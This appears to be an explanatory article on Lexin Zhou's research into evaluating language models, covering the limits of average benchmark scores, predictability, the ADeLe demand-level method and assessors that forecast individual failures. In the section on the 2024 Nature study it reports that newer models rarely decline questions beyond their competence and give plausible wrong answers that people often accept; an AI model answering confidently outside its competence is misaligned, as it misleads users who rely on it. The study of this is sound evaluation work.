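# Lexin Zhou on Replacing Average Benchmark Scores with Capability-Based Evaluation

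## What does Lexin Zhou hold, and why might an average benchmark score mislead?

Lexin Zhou is a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI systems, mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhou earned an undergraduate degree in Valencia under the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and a master's degree at Cambridge, spent a year at Microsoft Research, and began a PhD at Princeton in September 2025. Zhou's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists the main interest as "designing robust evaluation methods that offer explanatory and predictive power". Such methods would let people explain why a model failed at a task and predict whether it will fail.

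Most claims about how good a model is rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or problems, called instances, usually with known answers. Researchers run the model on every instance, mark the answers and report the percentage correct, which is called the aggregate score. This score measures performance, meaning how the model did on those particular instances. A capability is a more general competence, such as logical reasoning, that many different tasks draw on. Performance is fairly messy evidence about capabilities. A model may fail a physics question because it reasons badly or because it doesn't know the physics, and it may pass one because it saw the same question in training.

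Zhou wants evaluators to go beyond the aggregate score. The position comes down to three claims:

1. Evaluators should measure capabilities against what tasks demand. They rate how much of each capability an instance requires, and place the model on the same scales.
2. With both sets of ratings, they can predict whether a model will succeed on a single instance that it has never seen. In a thread on the social network Bluesky, Zhou (2025) gave the rule of thumb: "the larger the supremacy of (model) abilities over (task) demands", the likelier the model is to succeed.
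3. People deciding where to use a model should go by those predictions, and keep it away from tasks where it will probably fail.

The rule of thumb is in Zhou's own words. The third claim comes from joint papers, and most of the work behind the position was also collaborative. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), the method that puts the first two claims into practice, appeared in a 2026 *Nature* paper with 26 authors.

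The idea is also older than Zhou's work on it. In 2017, Hernández-Orallo was already arguing that evaluation should derive a system's expected performance from its capabilities and the demands of the task. In a 2026 post arguing for their method, the ADeLe Team rely heavily on the premise that a moderate number of capabilities underlies all cognitive tasks, and that humans, animals and machines have them to different degrees. They credit this premise to Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book, *The Measure of All Minds*.

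### What an average leaves out

An aggregate score depends on the mix of questions as well as the model. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones. It scores 80% on a benchmark where four in five questions are easy, but the same model scores 35% where four in five are hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the ADeLe paper, argues that aggregate scores can't serve as estimates of what a system is able to do because they are "a function of the benchmark and the AI system".

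Real benchmarks have quite uneven mixes of questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, according to The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). A model that improved only at mathematics would rank higher on the exam, but a firm looking for help with customer service would learn almost nothing from the new ranking.

Averaging also combines a model's strengths and weaknesses into one number. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy on counting stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as overall accuracy rose from model to model. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Qwen 3.8 Max but lower on colour perception. No model led on every ability, and two models with similar overall scores could have different weaknesses. Someone choosing between them for work that involves counting objects in photographs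 would want to see their counting scores.

The ADeLe preprint gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. That average doesn't distinguish between problems, so it gives no reason to expect the model to solve a very easy AIME problem and fail a very hard one. Zhou and the other authors add that the score is a poor predictor of performance even on other mathematics benchmarks.

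They conclude that nobody can make informed estimates about single items from such a score, which is slightly too strong. A forecaster who gives every AIME problem a 79.8% chance of being solved will be about right on the total. But the forecaster can't tell which problems the model is more likely to solve, and a user with a single problem needs to know that.

How much this matters depends on what people use the model for. In the early decades of AI, a system typically did one job. If the job was reading handwritten postcodes, a large sample of postcodes was a good test because the system would go on to read similar ones. The ADeLe Team point out that averages rely on this match between test and deployment conditions, and that it doesn't hold for general-purpose models. People use the same language model for tax questions, code and medical letters. No benchmark is a representative sample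 of all these uses, partly because nobody knows what people will ask for next year.

### Predictability as a goal in its own right

Zhou and fourteen co-authors developed the argument at length in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They describe six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, with the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and B's on how foggy it is. Both conditions affect C and D. The results of E and F follow no pattern that a simple rule can capture. The average doesn't help a passenger choose among the six, but one who knew the patterns could do fairly well with A by checking the map and taking the train if the road has too many bends.

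The paper then defines unpredictability as the error that remains when the best available predictor has done its work. In the simplest case:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

The letters i, s and u stand for the instance, the system and the user. V is the quality of the outcome, which may be success or failure, and v is how the attempt turned out. The predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes in advance, F is the family of predictors possible with a given amount of data and computing power, and S is a penalty for being wrong. A common choice for S is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

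In the car example, suppose each of system A's trips either succeeds or fails outright. Someone who knows only the average would predict a 62.5% chance of success every time and get a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Knowing the road as well can bring the score close to zero, the best possible score.

Under this definition, chance limits how predictable an outcome can be. If the outcome is the toss of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor can't score below 0.21. A system that always fails is also perfectly predictable, so predictability can't be the only goal.

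The authors therefore want a trade-off between predictability and performance. Their example is the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents attempt navigation tasks. An agent named Sparklemotion was more accurate than one named Juohmaru but much less predictable. The authors suggest that Juohmaru could be the preferable agent when the two qualities are plotted together.

It's a little unclear how far they would take this. In the paper's abstract they want predictability "prioritised over performance", and they don't limit this to dangerous uses. In the body they also make a milder claim, that more predictable systems are preferable all else being equal, which is hard to dispute. The stronger claim seems to depend on how much harm an error does and who can step in. One system might be right 95% of the time but make errors nobody can foresee, while another is right 80% of the time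 and fails in ways everybody can see coming. A hospital that can pass the foreseeable 20% to a doctor should probably choose the second, while someone who wants film recommendations should choose the first.

### Errors on easy questions

A user without a formal predictor might use common sense and trust a model with anything that looks easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 study in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, tested whether that works. The study is now dated, since all 32 of its models came out between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, trained only on large bodies of text. The researchers called the others "shaped-up" because developers had trained them further to follow instructions or to please human raters.

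The models worked on five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example by shortening the talks in a conference agenda and moving everything after them

The researchers gave each model every question in 15 different phrasings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. They sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals, excuses and text that didn't answer the question. The researchers also ran two studies with people. In the first, participants said how hard they expected the questions to be, and the researchers used these responses to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong.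 In the second, participants judged whether model outputs were right.

Accuracy rose with newer and larger models, as expected. It fell as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty helped predict where models would fail. But models still failed many easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Science was the only real exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty. In general, average scores rose without any range of difficulty becoming reliable enough for users to stop checking answers. One example is a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then gets it right when the user types the sum with a plus sign.

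In the GPT family, avoidance fell from generation to generation, apart from a small rise with GPT-3.5-turbo, and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Wrong answers that looked plausible replaced much of it. The models also didn't avoid more questions as difficulty increased, when avoidance would have been most useful. In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, an article about the study, Zhou complained that newer models "rarely avoid answering questions beyond their competence".

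The participants who checked the outputs didn't make up for this. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, they typically mistook wrong answers for right ones between 10% and 40% of the time. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which both the models and the participants made few errors, and answers to both are easy to check.

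The words "less reliable" in the title deserve some caution because they depend on counting a wrong answer as worse than no answer. That is reasonable for a medical question but less clearly so for a crossword clue. Also, much of the avoidance in the raw models was output that nobody could read as an answer. A newer model that produces attempted answers instead of such output will look less prudent on this measure, though few users would prefer the older model.

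The authors acknowledge that most of their participants were not experts, that they didn't know how often real users choose each of the 15 phrasings, and that they left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. In a later online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from the next batch of models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the examples show that such failures still happened but not how often.

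Models have become far better at easy questions since then. The best current evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that most people can solve without special knowledge, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, those five solved every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average dropped to 85.8%.

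Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers out of four right only about 89% of the time. More strikingly, models with similar best efforts can differ widely in consistency. Among twelve representative models, the score for succeeding at least once never fell below 98.5%, while the score for succeeding consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

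This supports the first half of Zhou's argument. A very high score on easy material still leaves failures that would surprise a user, and the score doesn't show where they are. *Humanity's First Exam* didn't test the second half. Its consistency scores are also aggregates, and nobody in the study tried to predict individual failures from the demands of the prompts. The results do hint that such prediction could work. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so knowing that a prompt depends on looking closely at a picture would already improve a forecast.

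The benchmark is also a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models would presumably fail less often on ordinary easy questions.

### When an average is enough

Average scores are easy to produce and compare. They require only an answer key, without the extra work of rating every instance for its demands, and two laboratories that run the same benchmark in the same way get scores on the same scale. When the task is fixed, a buyer can also use them to predict how well a model will perform. If a company processes 10,000 similar invoices a month and tests two models on a random sample of them, scores of 98% and 95% mean it can expect about 200 errors a month from the first model and 500 from the second. Unless some errors are much worse than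 others, those scores are enough to choose between the models.

The ADeLe Team concede this. They call averaging "a useful evaluation paradigm for assessing task-specific performance", and object only when people use it to evaluate general-purpose systems. That allows a much simpler remedy than theirs. The Conversation recommends that people write their own tests, based on what they need AI to do, and compare new models on those. This seems like good advice for somebody with a steady workload, and it requires no theory of capabilities. It works less well for a developer releasing a model to millions of strangers, or for any user whose next task is unlike the last.

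There is also evidence in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* that averages can carry a lot of the available information. It reports an earlier attempt to forecast which tasks each agent in the Animal-AI Olympics would complete, with these Brier scores:

| What the forecast used | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The most common outcome, every time | 0.453 |
| The overall success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
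| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent's identity and three features of the task | 0.154 |
| The agent's identity and all features of the task | 0.148 |

Using each agent's own average instead of the overall rate cut the error by 0.072. Adding everything known about the task cut it by another 0.028, or about 16% of the remaining error. That second improvement is real, but smaller than a reader might expect from the case against averages.

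The comparison makes the average look somewhat more useful than it would be to a user with a single model, because it pools many agents, and averages help tell strong agents from weak ones. A single model's average is the same for every task, so predicting which tasks are safer requires information about the tasks themselves.

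## How can a model's capabilities be measured against what a task demands?

ADeLe describes tasks using 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating how much a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without changing the thinking it needs.

The cognitive part of ADeLe comes from a list of 14 capabilities that Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold drew up in 2019 from research on people, animals and machines. Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues later used the list to mark whether a work task needed each capability. Zhou and colleagues kept the parts that apply to language models, split some of them, added the other rubrics, and replaced the yes-or-no marks with demand levels from 0 to 5+.

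### What a rating means

Each rubric describes six levels and gives three examples of each. In the attention rubric, finding an X in a row of Os is level 1, and locating ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport is level 4. Most of the knowledge rubrics follow the stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues also give the levels a shared meaning. A question is at level l when a sample of 10^l people (1,000 people for level 3) has more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. The 95% threshold implies that about 26% of people could answer a question at level 1, 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.003% at level 5.

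These figures are hard to reconcile with the rubrics. High-school science is level 3, but surely more than three people in a thousand remember enough of it to answer a typical question. Researchers on a follow-up project are trying to link the levels to the world's population. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an outside analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, used some of that project's data but treated the extrapolation to all of humanity as too fragile to rely on. For now it seems safer to read the levels as an ordered series of descriptions.

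The supplement gives full demand profiles for two questions, one about population and one about a 58-year-old male patient:

| Demand | Population question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 0 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | 1 | 2 |
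| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 1 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 |
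| Volume | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows are extraneous dimensions. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume follows the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten easy additions in one question demand no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake, so it is less likely to get the whole question right.

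A third extraneous dimension, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, rather than a level. A multiple-choice question with four options therefore scores 75.

The rubrics don't entirely separate these features from the cognitive demands. In the attention rubric, for example, a question about who wrote the rules of boxing is at level 2 with four possible answers and at level 3 with eight answers and a longer introduction. Adding wrong answers therefore raises the attention rating as well as the unguessability.

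The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the questions. They gave it one rubric and one question at a time and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks produced 289,944 ratings. The benchmarks are all in text and include law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and questions about the order of events.

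### From ratings to an ability

The team then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the whole battery. Ideally, they would measure each capability with questions that demand nothing else, but such questions are rare. Covering every combination of levels would take 6^19 questions, or about 600 trillion.

They settled for a simpler rule. A question at level 3 for some capability counts towards that capability only if none of its other demands is above 3. Both questions in the table are at level 2 for identifying relevant information. The population question counts towards that capability because 2 is its highest level, but the medical question doesn't, because a model that fails it may lack the medical knowledge. The medical question counts towards applied science at level 5 instead.

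For each capability, the team then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. In its basic form:

P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here a is the model's ability, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as the demand d rises. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. Instead of a, the team reports the area under the curve, which can't be negative and is almost equal to a when the curve starts near 100%.

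For knowledge of natural science, the rule leaves 3,785 instances: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Meta model in the study, gets 62% of them right, and its ability is 4.3. It should therefore solve about half of the questions at level 4.3, a larger share below that level and a smaller share above it.

Now suppose somebody repeats the 699 hardest questions 500 times. Accuracy falls below 40%, because nearly the whole test is now at level 5. But the success rate at each level is the same as before, so the ability is still 4.3. The team argues for abilities over aggregate scores largely because of this property.

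It holds for exact copies, but a different set of level 5 questions could well change the ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes two questions at level 5 for reasoning, one that demands little else and one that is at level 5 on everything. The second is presumably much harder, yet both count equally towards the reasoning ability.

A related problem arises when a model's abilities are uneven. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal science but only 1 in natural science, and it fails a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. The failure counts against its formal science ability, which was high enough for the question, and the calculation for natural science ignores the question.

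Zhou and colleagues accept part of this, writing that their rule makes the results depend on how demands are correlated in the battery and that calibration may suffer when questions mix several demands. According to the outside analysis, a better calculation would probably leave the overall trends much the same. That seems plausible, but it is less reassuring for somebody who wants to know whether one model's ability is 4.3 or 3.8.

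### What changes with size and reasoning

A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile. In the profiles Zhou and colleagues report, knowledge depends mostly on model size. It is high in the largest models and lower in small ones, including distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have clearly higher abilities in logical and quantitative reasoning than other models. They are also better at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the models also differ in many other ways.

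The result on mind modelling needs particular caution because, as the team point out, it rests on only about 300 instances. Some of these are also odd tests of social understanding. One is a multiple-choice logic question about a celebrity deciding whether to answer gossip. GPT-4o and the human raters both rated it level 5, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. The team call such cases strange and suggest that either both ratings are wrong or something outside their dimensions affected the result.

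Increasing model size also seems to bring diminishing returns. In both the Llama and the distilled DeepSeek families, nearly all abilities rose only a little from the second-largest model to the largest.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

The same ratings can describe a benchmark. The team look for sensitivity and specificity, which together bear on construct validity. A benchmark is sensitive if it covers a wide range of levels on the capability it claims to measure, and specific if it demands little of anything else.

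Many of the 20 benchmarks fall short on one or both. A set of Civil Service Examination questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other capabilities, so a low score could have several causes. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA are meant to measure reasoning about time, but their questions cover too narrow a range of levels to separate a fairly good model from a very good one.

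This affects the long-running dispute over whether language models can reason. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues examine twelve benchmarks that researchers have used as evidence on one side or the other. One distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solves nearly every problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It gets 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model reasons, depending on which of these scores they used.

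The ratings suggest a less dramatic reading:

| Benchmark | Usual level of reasoning demands | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K | Low | Few |
| MATH500 | 2 to 3 | Formal science |
| GPQA Diamond | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
| OlymMATH, easy | About 3, some 4 | Formal science |
| OlymMATH, hard | Mostly 4 | Formal science |
| USAMO 2025 | 4 to 5 | Formal science, volume, atypicality |

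The model reasons well enough for GSM8K but usually not for hard olympiad problems. The team therefore want to ask how much models reason, and at which levels, instead of whether they can reason. They also show that a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily demand more reasoning. GPQA Diamond, the harder part of a set of expert science questions called GPQA, demands slightly less reasoning than the full set, and its extra difficulty comes mostly from the knowledge it requires.

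They apply the same approach to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. It reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once the puzzles become large enough. According to the team, larger puzzles mainly add volume, while the reasoning demands stay moderate. This is convincing for the Towers of Hanoi, where extra discs mean many more steps of the same procedure. But the team reached this explanation after the fact, by comparing published results with their own ratings. They leave it to future work to build questions that raise the reasoning demand while holding volume constant.

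### Why fix the capabilities in advance?

The team chose 18 dimensions, but it could instead have estimated the number from test results using factor analysis. This method looks for a few hidden factors that explain why many models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Around the same time, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the results differ mostly because the two studies sampled different models.

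They have a similar objection to item response theory, a standard method in educational testing. It estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, based on who answered which questions correctly. ADeLe uses the same curve. But item response theory rates a question as hard when a particular group of test-takers often failed it, so the difficulty can change with the group. The usual versions also can't estimate the difficulty of a question that nobody has attempted.

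The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, is another population-based measure. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls it promising but notes that all its scores change when Epoch AI, the research group behind it, adds models or benchmarks. Unlike a demand level, an index score also doesn't come with a description of what the model can do.

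There is still a good case for such measures. They can work from existing results, without rubrics or an annotator, and nobody has to decide beforehand which capabilities matter. If models' strengths mostly rise together, one number will rank them quite well, and a shift in the scale does little harm if the order stays the same. Researchers have also used item response theory to pick small subsets of a benchmark that estimate a model's full score, which saves money.

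The team replies that human populations are fairly stable, but AI models change so quickly that analysts using population-based methods would have to redo the work every year. Those methods may still be sound for people. The team's argument is strong for anyone who wants to compare models across several years, but it matters less to a buyer choosing among current models.

### Can GPT-4o's ratings be trusted?

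ADeLe does not depend on a population of models, but it relies heavily on one annotator, GPT-4o. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on levels through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements over several rounds. The team measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. The five people averaged 0.83 with one another before they settled their differences. Compared with the agreed levels, GPT-4o scored 0.86, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.74.

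This is decent agreement, though the index penalizes disagreement fairly lightly. By its usual formula, two raters who always differ by one level on a six-level scale would still score about 0.83. One level is a large gap here, because each step is supposed to mean a tenfold change in how many people it takes to find a correct answer.

GPT-4o's bigger errors also seem to be overestimates. Across 900 instances, the team found cases where it rated a demand at least two levels above the human consensus, but none where it rated one that far below. They take the absence of low ratings as a sign of quality, but ratings that are too high would tend to inflate measured abilities. For example, the human raters thought a question about the results of fertilisation required no knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o put it at level 4. GPT-4o's correct answer to that question was therefore counted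 as a success at level 4.

Another worry is that GPT-4o was both an annotator and one of the 15 models tested. The team checked whether it failed more often on questions where its ratings differed from the human ones, and found almost no relationship (an average correlation of −0.06). Shuffling the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions also left its ratings nearly unchanged. These checks make a serious bias less likely, but they can't show that the levels are right because, as Zhou and colleagues say, demand levels have no ground truth and the human raters aren't a gold standard either.

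It is also unclear whether the 18 dimensions are all separate. Most correlations between the ratings are low or moderate, but two are above 0.8. Both involve the dimension of conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which also correlates closely with logical reasoning and the three metacognition rubrics. The team answer that two dimensions are redundant only if nobody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. By this test, most of the 18 are probably distinct. For instance, a syllogism can demand level 4 logical reasoning but no mind modelling, and a story about somebody's false belief can demand level 4 mind modelling but no quantitative reasoning.

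Such questions can be imagined, but the battery may not contain enough of them to measure each ability separately. A more direct check is to take only the questions where no other demand is higher than the one being tested, and see whether models fail more often as that demand rises. They do for every dimension except spatio-physical reasoning, though the relationship is weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge and social science. The team attributes these results to the benchmarks having too few relevant questions, which may be right. Until there are more, measurements of those four abilities deserve less confidence than the rest.

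### What happens above level 5?

The newest of the original 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and some abilities were already estimated above 5. In the outside analysis of 21 models, which includes none from Anthropic's Claude family, at least one has passed level 5 on every group of dimensions tracked. The battery has no ratings above 5, so estimates beyond that level are extrapolations.

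Such extrapolations can be very sensitive to small changes in the results. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of questions at level 3 and 80% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points gives an ability of about 8.4. With 78% at level 5, the ability would be about 7.7. A few mislabelled answers could cause that difference. The team limit the problem by assuming that every model's success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight in the fit. This makes the curves steadier, but the highest abilities then partly reflect the assumption.

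Level 5 itself has few test instances for some capabilities. In the results for OpenAI's o1, the level 5 estimate is based on 699 instances for natural science, but only 19 for attention and one for verbal expression.

The scales have no upper limit, so Zhou and colleagues are right that they don't saturate, but a strong model can still run out of hard questions. They propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set that divides questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. The battery would also need many harder questions, and they suggest less adversarial versions of those in Humanity's Last Exam as one source. Scores for older models should change little, because those models would mostly fail the new questions. Without harder questions, ADeLe can show that a current model is above level 5 but can't reliably measure by how much.

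## Can demand levels predict which single tasks a model will fail?

Demand levels can predict single failures well enough to be useful, though much better for some models than for others. Predictions are good on the kinds of questions the predictor was trained on, but get worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially for reasoning models.

### A small model that predicts a larger one

Researchers tried to predict failures on individual questions before the demand ratings existed. They used an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates how likely a model is to succeed before the model answers. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built an assessor for data wrangling, which here means putting messy dates, names or phone numbers into a single format. It predicted the results of four GPT-3 models from OpenAI and 22 models from Google.

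The assessor was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the outcome. For each piece of text, it received 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether the text contained a dash or began with a digit, rather than the text itself. It also received a few details such as the model's size. The researchers trained it on about 194,000 results and tested it on 38,000 others. They put every model's results on a given question in the same set, so the assessor couldn't learn one model's result on a question in training and use it to predict another's in testing.

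They then tried a simple rule that excluded any prompt where the assessor estimated GPT-3's chance of success at below 1%. The rule rejected 5,340 of roughly 25,000 test prompts. The GPT-3 models had failed on 5,114 of these, or 46% of all their failures, and had answered the other 226 correctly. Accuracy would rise from about 55% on all the prompts to 69% on the remaining ones.

The saving is real, but the assessor was overconfident that the models would fail the cases it rejected. It gave them less than a 1% chance of success on each case, and they got about 4% right.

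### How to score a forecast

AUROC measures how well an assessor ranks questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the forecasts for four questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model succeeds on the first and third. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

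Calibration error (ECE) measures whether the probabilities are right on average. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 of 100 questions with a forecast of 0.8, and on 30 of another 100 with a forecast of 0.3. The gaps between forecast and success rate are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is their average, 0.05.

A useful assessor needs both a low calibration error and a high AUROC. An assessor that forecasts a model's average score for every question has almost no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because all its forecasts are tied.

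The 2022 assessor reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the GPT-3 models. GPT-3's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its output, did slightly better at 0.93, but measuring this confidence requires running GPT-3. The assessor's more serious limitation is that its features only suit data wrangling. For example, one feature is whether a prompt contains a dash, which won't help predict success on a law exam. Demand levels apply to both data wrangling and law questions.

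### Subtracting demands from abilities

The simplest way to use demand levels is to compare them directly with a model's abilities. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels below what the question demands.

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formula. They put the gap between each ability a and demand d through the logistic curve that they use to measure abilities, with its steepness k set to 1. Written σ(a − d), this gives the following chances for the toy example:

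| Ability | Demand | Gap | Chance of success from this gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

Someone then has to combine the four chances into one forecast. Their arithmetic mean is 0.67, their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 0.52, and their minimum is 0.12. Only the minimum clearly agrees with the prediction of failure.

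The right choice depends on whether strengths can make up for a weakness. Sometimes they can, as when a person recognises a friend by voice because it is too dark to see a face. But good logical reasoning usually won't supply a missing medical fact.

The team use a generalised mean, which covers all three options:

S = [ (p₁^r + … + pₙ^r) / n ]^(1/r)

Here the p's are the chances for the 18 demands, plus one term for how easy the question is to guess. Setting r to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, r near 0 gives the geometric mean, and a very negative r approaches the minimum. The team tried r values of 1, 0.25 and 0, and got average AUROCs of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.74.

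That is decent for a formula that needs no training, although the abilities came from the same battery of questions. Its probabilities are less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.11 even at the best setting for r.

The formula also gives too little weight to a single weakness. If we ignore guessing, a model with a 0.95 chance on each of 17 demands and a 0.12 chance on the last still has a geometric mean of 0.85, so the formula would predict success on a question that requires something the model lacks.

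### The main test

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of their 15 models, using the 18 demand levels and unguessability as its 19 features. Unlike the formula, a random forest can learn that a certain shortfall usually causes the model to fail the task.

They compared it with two assessors that work from the question's text. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing word meanings. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success.

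The team tested all three assessors on held-out questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks they hadn't trained on. The last two tests are out of distribution. The table gives the average AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Test | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.011) | 0.81 (0.032) | 0.84 (0.043) |
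| New tasks | 0.81 (0.022) | 0.74 (0.047) | 0.79 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.037) | 0.48 (0.114) | 0.69 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, demand levels only tie with the fine-tuned Llama at ranking questions, though their probabilities are better. They are also much cheaper to train on: 4 seconds on a laptop processor for each model, against 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. (This leaves out the cost of having GPT-4o rate the questions.)

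The advantage of demand levels grows as questions become less familiar. The assessor that uses word embeddings does worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it learned which vocabulary went with success in the benchmarks it trained on.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between models. On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor has an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The fine-tuned Llama has 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for o1. For o1, the demand-based assessor is therefore barely better than the fine-tuned Llama at ranking questions, and its other advantage is calibration, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095.

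The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because GPT-4o, which rated the demands, is a far stronger reader than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. When Zhou and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rate the demands instead, the AUROCs were 0.80 on familiar tasks, 0.76 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. With both methods using models of the same size, demand levels predicted less well than the rival method on familiar and new tasks, and slightly better on new benchmarks. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, worked about as well as GPT-4o's.

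The main comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, the model's own confidence. Zhou and colleagues write that external assessors predict better than confidence does, and they cite a study of more than 100 tasks in which an assessor did. But GPT-3's confidence predicted slightly better than the 2022 assessor, so confidence would have been worth including.

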